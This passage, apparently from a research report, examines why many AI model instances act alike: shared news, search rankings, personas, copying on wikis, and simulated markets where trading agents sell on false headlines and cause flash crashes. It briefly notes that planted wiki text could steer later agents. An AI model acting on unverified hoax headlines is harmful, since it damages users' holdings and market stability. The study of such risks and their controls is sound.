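So far the shared input has come and gone while the differences between contexts stayed fixed, but those differences might also shrink over time, as happens in some animal populations. Canadian lynx populations in widely separated regions rose and fell together for many decades, and in 1953 the statistician P. A. P. Moran proposed that shared weather could keep them synchronized even if no animal moved between regions.

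Let *x* be the amount by which one population is above or below its normal size, and let each year's value depend on the last:

*x*(next year) = *kx*(this year) + weather,

where *k* lies between −1 and 1. Let a second population, *y*, follow the same rule with the same *k*. If both have identical weather, it cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other, and the gap between *x* and *y* is multiplied by *k* every year. With *k* = 0.5, two populations that start 100 animals apart differ by only 0.1 of an animal after ten years. If the weather in the two regions is only partly alike, with a correlation of 0.6, the populations also end up with a correlation of 0.6. The starting sizes have no lasting effect.

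When the Rotterdam story enters the cook's conversation, however, the forty earlier messages about menus are still in the context and can influence every later response. This is closer to *k* = 1, where a gap of 100 between two populations stays at 100 however long they share the same weather. There is no general reason for a year of shared headlines to make the cook's assistant resemble the trader's.

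Starting differences between conversations can still fade in systems that condense or clear the context. A summary may drop the details that set one conversation apart, while the operator's instructions return in full each time. Many instances finish their task within minutes, too soon for their contexts to converge gradually. But instances can act together even if their differences don't fade. In the threshold example, 98% of the instances acted although their contexts never became more alike.

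Trading agents can quickly converge on the same stocks even without contact. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents from four model families paper accounts of $100,000 each and ran them for seven US trading days in October 2026. The agents worked in groups of ten, some isolated and others sharing message boards or notes. In two of the families, groups that could communicate came to hold far more of the same stocks than the isolated group did. But isolated groups converged too, sometimes completely. Similar training and common market information could both have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Fayaz and colleagues conclude that any measure of herding should subtract the convergence that occurs among agents with no contact.

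### Weighing public against private information

Economists have a standard model of how much weight a public message should get, published by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in 2002. Each person receives a private signal about the state of the world, and everyone sees one public signal. People want their actions to fit the true state, but they may also want to match what others do. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) builds on this model and explains that the public signal becomes more valuable the more people want to coordinate, because everyone else has it too.

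Let *r* be the importance of matching others, from 0 to just under 1, and let precision mean one divided by the variance of a signal's error. In Morris and Shin's solution, the weight on the public signal is

*w* = public precision / (public precision + (1 − *r*) × private precision),

and the rest goes to the private signal. If the two are equally precise and nobody cares about matching, each gets a weight of one half. Everyone then shares half of the public signal's error, and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5. At *r* = 0.5, the public signal's weight rises to two thirds and the correlation to 0.8. At *r* = 0.9, the correlation is 0.99.

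In this model, people who combine two equally good pieces of evidence in the best possible way still end up with a correlation of 0.5, and so would AI instances that reasoned perfectly. Better private information lowers the correlation but doesn't remove it. If the private signal is nine times as precise as the public one and *r* = 0, the public signal gets a weight of only one tenth and the correlation falls to 0.1. At that correlation, ten thousand instances are worth only about ten independent ones.

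The value of *r* depends on the task. A cook gains nothing from buying the same fish as other cooks, but a trader who expects others to sell can gain by selling first. A widely read rumour may therefore be worth acting on even if the trader's assistant doubts it.

Training can act as a further public signal. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI agents choosing carriers start with the same expectations instead of learning them from one another. Agents that begin with the same view can settle on one choice in the first round, while a crowd of people may need several rounds of imitation.

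### When private information wins

Private information can outweigh the influence of the crowd, and the clearest example comes from experiments at the US Federal Reserve. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory study of 32 finance professionals in London, using AI agents instead of people. An asset was worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal, white or blue, that pointed to the right value 70% of the time, and could also see the price and all earlier trades. The traders said in advance what they would do on each signal. Hansen and Lee call a decision "rational" if the trader would buy on the signal pointing to 100 and sell on the signal pointing to 0.

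In one version of the experiment, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so following the private signal was always best. The AI agents did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the price reacted too slowly, so herding was sometimes the better choice. The AI agents followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, against 51% for the professionals. The AI agents never herded, although it would have been better to do so in more than a third of cases. The professionals herded in only about 5% to 6% of decisions. More of the difference came from professionals who chose not to trade on one or both signals.

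The agents' written reasons suggest why they ignored the crowd. Most calculated the asset's value from the signal alone, getting 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. In a later version of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) give an example in which four of the last six traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. One agent planned to sell on a bad signal because 30 is less than 62. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 83 even after a bad signal, so the agent should have bought.

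These agents resisted other traders' actions, which is different from resisting a text that everyone reads. Two further tests come closer to a shared input, and both moved many agents at once. When Hansen and Lee added a line to the prompt saying when herding was the best choice, agents in the slow-price version went from never herding to herding in 47% of decisions. When the researchers made red the good signal and green the bad one, against the usual association, the share of "rational" decisions in that version fell to 51%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, but the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. All the models tested are now old, so the percentages may not carry over to current ones.

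Other experiments have found AI agents more prone to herding than people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) built on a well-known study of music downloads. Agents with different assigned tastes saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some populations, agents also saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. The researchers compared these populations' recommendations with those of agents that couldn't see the counts. Averaged over 13 models, the difference was about nine times as large as among people when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when the most popular came first. The comparison with people is rough, because people in the original study listened to the music and downloaded it. Reasoning models herded less than others, and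 GPT-5 came close to the human level.

The two results are compatible if private information outweighs public information mainly when it is clear and bears directly on the choice. Hansen and Lee's agents had a signal with a stated accuracy and could turn it into a price with one line of arithmetic. An agent choosing among 48 unfamiliar titles had only an assigned taste as private information, and the counts were the most definite information in its context. The form of the public information may also matter. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) revisited an experiment in which an agent read a tally of other agents' answers. When the agent instead had to work out the others' opinions from a discussion, herding fell sharply, and in some set-ups it disappeared.

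### How little assigned personas change

Giving GPT-4o different personas did little to change its overall stock picks in a study by Steven Edwards, which Quantpedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* summarises and quotes. Edwards wrote 100 investor personas, including value investors, momentum traders and contrarians, and had each pick 50 US stocks. The 50 stocks mentioned most often across all 100 personas overlapped by 92% with the list from a single neutral prompt. Twenty-five personas were enough to reproduce about 88% of the full group's list.

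The personas named 1,059 different stocks between them, so the 92% figure doesn't mean that their portfolios were nearly identical. The variety came from their less common choices, while their most common choices remained those of the model without a persona. These shared choices matter most for a market, because orders for the same stocks add up, while the other orders are spread thinly over many stocks.

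*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found a similar concentration of answers when it compared two ways of predicting how a population would react to an event. When a model was asked directly for the spread of reactions, it gave the most popular option 36% on average. When 40 agents with distinct characters each chose separately, the most popular option got 69%. The agents usually converged on the answer that seemed most reasonable. The study compared their choices with the model's own estimate, so it doesn't show how real people would have divided.

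Personas also had little effect when the task rewarded being different, or when the persona was itself a tendency to herd. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models with personas based on 50 human participants were still much worse than people at giving answers that differed from their partner's. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) gave 16 of 32 simulated traders a tendency to follow the majority and told all 32 how many others used each trading style. Those 16 were hardly more likely than the others to switch to the popular style.

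Hansen and Lee also gave their agents different profiles, and reported in 2025 that the results were "strikingly similar". Their later figures vary more, with the share of "rational" decisions ranging from 54% for a robo-adviser to 90% for a typical human. Most of that difference came from agents that followed one signal and declined to trade on the other. With those decisions included, the share ranged only from 90% to 97%. No profile led to any herding.

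Some studies do find large effects. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores on personality questionnaires. But these questionnaires cover the same traits that the persona describes, so an agent only has to repeat them. To choose stocks, an agent has to work out what a trait implies for a particular decision.

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, showed how that step can fail. They built three games about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft, all with the same structure and possible actions. Ten personas played each game on three models. A persona that "prefers learning through conversation" tended to talk to characters in all three games, because its description practically named the action. More abstract personas behaved differently from one game to the next. When they removed the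 action words from one of the most consistent personas but kept its psychological content, its consistency across games fell by 95%.

A persona that bears directly on the choice can act as a shared input. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), three agents competed for a resource that could serve only one. When all three had the same cautious personality, they overloaded it 25% of the time, about the rate expected if each agent independently requested it one time in three. With other shared personalities, the rate rose as high as 89%.

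Different personas capture only some of the differences between real conversations, which also involve different tasks and facts. In Wang and colleagues' games, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how agents gathered information as the persona did. Agents from all three models read the most in the computer story, talked the most in the disease story and ran the most tests in the theft story. A cook's assistant and a trader's assistant are therefore more likely to respond differently to the same news than two traders' assistants with different personalities.

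## Web pages and documents that many instances read

The cook's assistant and the trader's assistant both read the Rotterdam report only if each one's search finds it. Both searches can find it because assistants turn long conversations into short queries, and search engines put a small number of pages near the top of the results.

### From a conversation to a search query

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee et al., 2026) examined 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' messages had more than 20 words, but almost all of the resulting search queries had fewer than about 15. A short query has little room for the details that distinguish one conversation from another. If a trader's assistant leaves out the client's holdings and a student's assistant leaves out the essay title, both might search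 for "Rotterdam port strike".

The model can also search for words the user never typed. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about home internet in the United States to small models behind ChatGPT and Gemini and recorded the searches. ChatGPT turned each question into about four queries and kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries, and a brand the user hadn't mentioned to 28%. These were often brands that the model also recommended when it couldn't search. Separate instances with similar training can therefore look for pages about the same companies.

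Instances that are asked the same question rarely send identical search queries. When Chen and Koudas sent ChatGPT the same question twice in one day, 2.7% of the distinct queries it produced appeared in both sets. The overlap between the pages it cited was higher, at 15%, since differently worded queries can find the same page. ChatGPT cited about three pages per answer, so with a 15% overlap, two answers to the same question would share less than one page on average.

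Other products repeat their search queries more. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. Perplexity used the same search query in all 50 runs for 298 of the 400 combinations of question and country, and ChatGPT did so for only two.

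Models also differ in how often they search. When Amani and colleagues gave four models the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. On prompts like these, even a page that ranked first in every search would reach only about one in seven GPT-5.3-chat instances.

### One ranking for many queries

Each product sends its queries to its own search engine, so its instances depend on the same index and ranking. In Chen and Koudas's tests, ChatGPT retrieved an average of 26 pages per question. It cited 43.8% of the pages that its search engine ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

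Part of this preference comes from the order in which the model reads the pages. Chen and Koudas gave the models eight sources in different orders, without letting them search. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when the source came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it in 57% to 59% of answers, regardless of position. For ChatGPT, a high rank therefore both brings a page into many contexts and makes the model more likely to cite it.

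An instance may read sources that it doesn't cite. Amani and colleagues found that some claims in the answers came from search results the answers didn't cite. If the trader's assistant retrieves the Rotterdam report but cites only the port authority, the report is still in its context and could affect its advice.

Popular subjects can crowd less popular ones out of search results. *The Crowded Embedding Space* mathematically models systems that arrange documents by meaning and retrieve those closest to the query. In this model, once there are enough documents about ordinary crime films, a search for film noir suddenly stops finding film noir. People with different interests would then get the same popular documents. The result is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial search engines.

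A page can also influence what an instance searches for next. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analysed 14.44 million search requests from AI agents. On average, 54% of the new words in a query had already appeared in text the agent had retrieved. Two assistants that read the Rotterdam report might both search for the union it names, and so find more of the same pages.

But agents with unrelated tasks mostly search for different things. *ITER* (2026) scored pairs of queries on how similar they were in meaning. Consecutive queries from one agent scored 0.66 on average, while queries from two randomly chosen runs scored 0.24. An assistant planning a menu is unlikely to come across shipping news unless something in its task leads there.

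### When a service reuses stored results

A service can save time and money by storing a result in a cache and reusing it. A simple cache reuses a result only when the same query comes in again, while a semantic cache also matches queries that mean the same thing in different words. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) tested semantic caching on real search queries. In the test data, 30% of queries had no paraphrase, so the cache could never reuse a result for them. Among queries with at least 20 versions, 96% could reuse a stored result. Caching therefore works best for popular questions, where it can give many users the same stored text, including any mistakes.

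Much of the repetition in agents' searches happens within a single task, and caching those repeated searches doesn't link separate instances. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) found that 30.5% of an agent's queries after its first turn exactly repeated an earlier query from the same task. The ten most common websites supplied 34% of search results, but according to the paper, this doesn't show that different customers requested the same pages.

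### How concentrated the cited sources are

Researchers can rarely see everything a search product retrieves, so most count citations instead. They often summarise the counts with the Gini index, which is 0 if every website gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one website gets nearly all of them.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, collected 712 questions that real users had asked about politics, health and the environment. They entered each one on the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and recorded the sources cited in the 2,848 answers. The Gini index for citations across websites was 0.68. The 25 most-cited websites received 23.8% of all citations, while about 59% of the others appeared only once. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) found a similar average Gini index of 0.715 for questions about four consumer markets between January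 and March 2026, with a range from 0.671 for Perplexity to 0.782 for Google's AI Mode.

Concentration varies much more when the comparison includes Chinese products. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked ten products 120 questions in March 2026, about half in Chinese and half in English. They asked each question once per product, in a new conversation, and collected 17,211 citations. The table gives the most-cited website for six of the products.

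| Product | Most-cited website | Share of the product's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | Baijiahao | 20.0% |
| Doubao | Toutiao | 13.6% |
| Qwen | Baidu | 10.1% |
| Perplexity | YouTube | 3.7% |
| ChatGPT | Wikipedia | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek | Taobao and Tmall | 3.1% |

The top 20 websites received 70.8% of Wenxin's citations but only 20.5% of DeepSeek's. Ownership seems to explain part of the difference. 24.4% of Wenxin's citations went to websites owned by its parent company, Baidu, 13.7 times those websites' share of the other products' citations.

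These figures count websites, but instances act on particular pages. In Liu and colleagues' test, ChatGPT made an average of 12.6 citations per question. Wikipedia's 3.2% share comes to about 0.4 citations per question, so at most about 40% of answers can have cited it, and those citations were spread over articles on many subjects. The cook's assistant might read about trout while the student's reads about Rotterdam, and the two articles might share no sentences. A page usually reaches far fewer instances than its website does, unless many people are asking about the same thing.

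Different products also lead to different pages. Among the ten products Liu and colleagues studied, each pair had about seven of their top 20 websites in common on average. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the exact pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited for the same questions. Even for the question with the most overlap, the average between two products was below 3%. Obscure subjects may be an exception, since *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI search products relied on a small set of shared sources for them.

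AI search may not be more concentrated than ordinary web search. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that most AI products cited less popular websites than ordinary search results did. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that sources were less concentrated, as measured by the Gini index, for Gemini and Grok than for traditional search engines, although the two AI products cited fewer sources.

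Instances that find the same sources can still give different answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared lists in ChatGPT's answers, such as product recommendations, using a score that is 1 when two lists have the same items in the same order. Among answers to the same query, pairs that cited the same websites scored 0.82 and pairs that cited different websites scored 0.77, so sharing sources made only a small difference. However, answers that cited the same websites might have used different pages from them, and ChatGPT might have read other pages that it didn't cite.

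### Trading agents with the same documents

In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Zichen Song varied how many retrieved documents simulated trading agents had in common while keeping everything else the same. An "overlap ratio" set the fraction they shared, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Every agent saw identical market data and traded under fixed, cautious risk limits, and none could communicate with the others. Song tested them on minute-by-minute cryptocurrency data.

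The average pairwise correlation between the agents' actions kept rising with the overlap ratio, from the 0.04 mentioned earlier to 0.41. The agents herded more, their combined position became more volatile, and their actions became more closely tied to the market. Sharing more documents did not systematically improve their average profits.

Unlike home batteries on one tariff, Song's agents interpreted the same prices alongside different documents. Their trades had a correlation of only 0.04, so the prices, risk limits and everything else they shared produced hardly any alignment.

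Even at a correlation of 0.41, agents often make different choices. Suppose two agents each buy half of the time and sell the other half. If they acted independently, they would make the same choice 50% of the time. A correlation of 0.04 raises that to 52%, and a correlation of 0.41 raises it to about 70%, so two agents with all their documents in common would still disagree in about three decisions out of ten. However, a large group at that correlation is equivalent to only the 2.4 independent agents calculated earlier.

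The evidence comes from one paper, which Song presented at a 2026 workshop on AI in finance, and it covers only cryptocurrency backtests. A backtest replays past prices, which normally can't react to the simulated orders. In a real market, the first agents to buy would push the price up, which might discourage the rest. Song also chose how much the agents' documents overlapped, whereas real instances may have few documents in common. If the 15% overlap between ChatGPT's cited pages is any guide, many would be near the lower end of Song's scale, even when answering the same question.

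*When Shippers Become Algorithms* also varied how much the agents' information overlapped in its simulated freight market. Each of the 50 agents chose from its own list of carriers, drawn at random from the same 20. Each carrier appeared on about 25% of the lists when they had five carriers, and on about 75% when they had 15. The OpenAI and Google models' choices became much more concentrated as the lists grew from 10 to 15 carriers. Claude's choices did not become more concentrated at any list length. The researchers attribute the shape of the increase mainly to overlap between the lists, and the difference between companies to the models themselves.

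### Copying on a wiki

In one case outside the laboratory, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left notes for one another on a few small German wikis, which are websites that anyone can edit, between 24 May and 22 June 2026. Each agent worked for about an hour on a timed series of questions about public statistics and remembered nothing afterwards, but its notes could help later agents with the same task.

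Four independent researchers published the record in September 2026. It contains 14,591 saved versions of 4,579 pages, with the full text after each edit. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses it to reconstruct what each agent could have seen before writing. An agent could see the page it was editing and a feed of the latest edits across the wiki. The analysis covers the 1,201 usernames that wrote on at least one page about the test questions. Together they made 5,929 edits. Usernames correspond only roughly to agents, because an agent could change its name and several agents sometimes used the same one.

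The feed of recent edits influenced where agents wrote. When an agent added to an existing page for the first time, its chance of choosing a given page roughly matched that page's share of the last 100 edits. Each new edit put the page back at the top of the feed, where the next agent could find it. A few pages therefore gained large audiences, even though agents showed little preference for pages that many others had already used.

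The agents also copied each other's wording. De Marzo and colleagues studied 17 cases in which agents could choose between two forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. If *A* is one of the forms, the probability that an agent writes it is

*P*(*A* | *ρ*) = *μ*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *μ*<sub>A</sub> − *μ*<sub>B</sub>)*ρ*.

Here *ρ* is the share of form *A* among the uses already on the page, not a correlation. The agent writes *A* with probability *μ*<sub>A</sub> when the page contains only the other form, *B*, and writes *B* with probability *μ*<sub>B</sub> when the page contains only *A*. De Marzo and colleagues call these probabilities floors and interpret them as the agent's own habits.

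Agents that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time. Suppose the floor for "#4" is 4%. On a page where 80% of the uses are "R4", the next agent writes "R4" with probability

0.05 + (1 − 0.05 − 0.04) × 0.80 = 0.778,

or about 78%. Changing the page from all "#4" to all "R4" would raise the probability from 5% to 96%. That difference of 91 percentage points is the page's pull on this choice.

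The pull was weaker where the models had habits of their own. For names that agents had invented on the wiki, the two floors averaged 0.09 in total, leaving a pull of 91 points. The pull was 77 points for near-synonyms such as "deadline" and "horizon", and 72 for typographic choices such as "CONFIRMED" and "confirmed".

When the page and the feed favoured different forms, agents followed the page in 72% of the 348 cases. If an agent had earlier used one near-synonym and then wrote on a page where the other was more common, it switched to the page's form 77% of the time. For invented names and typography, it switched about half of the time.

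These percentages probably overstate how strongly a web page would affect instances doing unrelated jobs. The wiki agents had similar tasks and good reason to use the same terms, since their notes had to make sense to other agents. They also wrote the pages themselves, so some agreement between a page and the next agent could come from similar models doing similar work. They risked nothing by choosing one term over another, while a trader's assistant that recommends a sale puts money at risk. The record also showed only what each agent could have read, not what it did read.

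### Why the wiki became a patchwork

Agents copied mainly from the page they were editing, so each page developed its own conventions and the wiki did not become uniform. Two uses on the same page were 19 percentage points more likely to match than two uses on different pages.

Suppose the first note on one page says "R4" and the first note on another says "#4". With the floors from the earlier example, the next agent has a 96% chance of writing "R4" on the first page and a 5% chance on the second. Both agents follow the same rule but read different text. Later agents then see their notes too.

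The copying rule also shows how slowly the pages would become alike. If *s* is the sum of the two floors, the *m*th note on each page multiplies the expected difference between the pages by

1 − *s*/*m*.

The difference in the share of "R4" begins at 100 percentage points. With *s* = 0.09, it is still about 68 points when each page has 100 notes. With *s* = 0.28, the average for typographic choices, it falls to about 30 points. Few pages had time to converge, since agents typically stopped editing a page within about an hour.

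The first agent to write on a page could therefore influence many later ones, as could anyone who planted text there. But that influence was strongest on the page itself. If all the agents had read and edited a single page, the same copying rule would have made most of them more likely to use whichever form appeared there first.

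## Breaking news and false headlines

The agents on the German wikis spread their work over many pages, so no single text reached all of them. A breaking news story can reach far more instances within minutes. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. US shares lost about $136 billion in value within minutes, because automated systems traded on the headline before anyone checked it. Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena of Texas A&M University use this case in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, where they test how AI trading agents respond to false news.

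Models also have trouble checking breaking news because their training data ends before the event and few other sources report it in the first minutes. Wang and Saxena showed the AP tweet to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model acting as a stock trader. With Obama's name in the text, Gemini sold its shares in 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies named the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When they changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96%. Gemini had apparently remembered the hoax without judging whether the claim was plausible, and memory can't help with a new hoax.

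OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was more cautious. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about the AP tweet and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. In 307 of those replies, it gave the need for confirmation as a reason. Waiting for a second source is sensible, but it fails if that source has only copied the first.

Much financial news isn't breaking in this sense. *Track or Follow?* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that 72% of news items reporting a company's earnings filing came out after the filing itself. An agent reading one of these later items can compare it with the filing, and the share price may already have moved.

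### One position and one headline

Wang and Saxena first tested single decisions. They told Luna, Gemini and a third model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, that each held 300 shares in a company, and asked for one order to buy, sell or hold. The prompt gave recent prices, what the shares had cost and the profit or loss so far. Half of the prompts also contained an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company's accounts by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

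The researchers combined nine recent price changes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise, with two headline conditions, two starting positions and three real companies. This gave 9 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 108 situations, and each model answered each one three times. At the start, the agent had either just bought the shares or already lost 3% on them.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case with the headline, and Luna sold in 77%. Each time, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Luna never traded without the headline, so the headline raised its selling rate by 77 percentage points. DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes traded on price alone. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought more after a fall if it had just bought the shares.

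A lower profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation had much the same effect as the investigation. A longer prompt, in which analysts summarised the market and a risk manager urged the trader to protect its capital, also made little difference. Across these variations, out of every 27 cases, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 and Luna in at least 20.

Wang and Saxena then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. The oldest was a fake press release in 2000 about the technology company Emulex. It cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes, according to the SEC account they cite. The researchers kept the release close to that account but replaced Emulex with one of their test companies. The table shows how often each model sold.

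| False report | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, 2013, with Obama's name removed | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna's caution therefore depended on the story. It asked for confirmation of an attack on a public building, but sold everything on a press release about a company whose shares it held. An agent's existing holdings also matter. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), which mainly tested an older model, found that fabricated news often changed an agent's trade and that the effect depended on what the agent was already about to do.

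### From single decisions to a market

A single order for 300 shares hardly moves a price, so Wang and Saxena put up to 800 simulated agents into a market with one stock. Each agent held 300 shares and bought or sold with the probabilities that Wang and Saxena had measured for one of the models. They set each decision to take 240 seconds, because TradingAgents, a popular open-source trading system, had needed at least that long in their tests. They also staggered the agents' starting times.

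The market ran for an hour in one-second steps. In each step, the price changed by

Δ*P* = *λ* × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise,

where *λ*, the effect of one share, started at $0.0004 and could rise fivefold as the price became more volatile. The stock's true value was always $100. Another group of simulated traders knew this, and for every dollar the price fell below $100 they bought 80 shares a second.

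Under steady selling, the price stops falling once the value traders buy as fast as everyone else sells. Given these numbers, selling *S* shares a second should therefore hold the price about *S*/80 dollars below its true value. If one large investor sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price should fall by $2.50. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%.

The false headline came ten minutes into the hour. Each agent had a 14/15 chance of receiving it, because 14 of the 15 published trading systems that Wang and Saxena reviewed take in news. They counted a flash crash whenever the price fell at least 5% below its true value within the hour. For comparison, US shares fell about 9% in the flash crash of May 2010 and recovered within an hour.

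With no agents in the market, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. It caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. The figures for Luna and Gemini were within 8 percentage points of these. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6% on average, and the agents' owners ended 5.2% worse off than if they had kept their shares.

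The rule of thumb explains only part of the result. If 200 agents each receive the headline with a probability of 14/15 and those who receive it sell 300 shares each within 240 seconds, they sell about 233 shares a second. That should lower the price by 2.9%, well short of a crash. The rest of the drop probably comes from each agent selling its whole position in one order. An order for 300 shares moves the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a volatile one, and several can arrive close together. When each sale was split into four smaller orders, 200 agents never caused a crash. With 400 agents, the steady selling alone should lower the price by 5.8%, and every run crashed even with split orders.

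The measured probabilities came from a limited set of situations, so in other runs Luna itself decided for every agent in the ten minutes after the headline. It saw prices that the agents' own sales had moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with the measured probabilities.

The old hoaxes also caused crashes. After the Emulex release, 200 agents of any of the three models caused a crash in 92% of runs. The AP tweet, however, had no effect on a market of Luna agents, because they kept their shares.

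### What made crashes rarer

Wang and Saxena changed one feature of the simulation at a time, using DeepSeek's probabilities for every population except the mixed one. The table gives the share of runs in which the headline caused a crash.

| Change | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Agents decide every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
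| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Positions of different sizes | 100% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five investor personas | 4% | 100% |
| Each agent on its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |

The five personas were a buy-and-hold saver, a momentum trader, a value investor, a cautious retiree and a day trader. They reduced how often DeepSeek chose to sell from 100% to 67%, mainly because the saver and the value investor kept their shares. This effect is larger than in many of the persona experiments described earlier, and an instruction to buy and hold bears directly on whether to sell. With 400 agents, though, about 250 still sold, more than enough for a crash.

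The personas also created a new problem by making falling prices a shared input, since momentum traders sell when prices fall. Luna didn't react to price changes when it had no persona. When a crash started elsewhere in the market, 400 Luna agents with the five personas deepened it from 9.2% to 12.7%. Even without personas, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the same crash to 17.3%.

Giving each agent its own decision time helped most, because it reduced the timing overlap. A rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose an agent comes across the headline at a random point in its cycle and its order arrives one full cycle later. If every cycle lasts 240 seconds, all of the orders arrive between four and eight minutes after the headline, at a rate of 1/240 of the agents per second. If the cycles vary evenly between 60 and 600 seconds, an order that arrives *t* seconds after the headline must come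 from an agent whose cycle *T* is between *t*/2 and *t*. In the busiest period, the share of agents whose orders arrive each second is then

(1/540) × ∫ d*T*/*T* (from *t*/2 to *t*) = ln 2 / 540 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 31% of the rate with equal cycles. At their busiest, 400 agents on varied cycles therefore sell about as fast as 123 agents on equal ones, and 600 agents sell about as fast as 185. The simulation fits this estimate. With varied cycles, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs and 600 agents in 97%. Spreading out the decisions roughly tripled the number of agents needed for a crash, but a larger population could still cause one.

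### Trading pauses and automatic halts

US exchanges already pause trading in a large stock after a sudden move. In the version Wang and Saxena simulated, the price can't go more than 5% above or below its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The headline never triggered this pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price and the limit kept moving down. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell by 8.2%.

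Two automatic controls outside the model worked much better. One froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. This reduced the average fall after the headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. The other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. With only the loss limit, 6% of runs with 400 agents still crashed, because many agents sold on the headline before they had lost anything. No run crashed when both controls were used together.

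The loss limit helped only because it made agents stop trading. When it was replaced with an ordinary stop-loss, which sells the shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits, and they sold too.

The agents' normal trading can also set off the freeze. In an hour with no shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A looser setting reduced these false alarms to 0.2 and 1.5.

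Requiring a second source prevented the crash completely when the check worked for every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. The check also had no effect on falls that began with prices instead of news.

Few published systems have such controls. Wang and Saxena inspected the code of seven and found that none enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. One exception is the system Feng and colleagues built, in which ordinary code sets every position and caps how far news can move it. The cap held in all of their attacks.

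### One stock, sold in one order

The number of agents needed for a crash depends heavily on the assumption that they all own the same stock. Real investors own different stocks, so many of their agents would have nothing to sell after a false report about one company. The simulated stock is also thinly traded. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run.

Each simulated agent also holds $30,000 of the stock. If real accounts held $3,000 each, 15,000 of them would have to sell to match those 1,500 agents. Each order would be smaller, and the split-order runs suggest that smaller orders do less damage.

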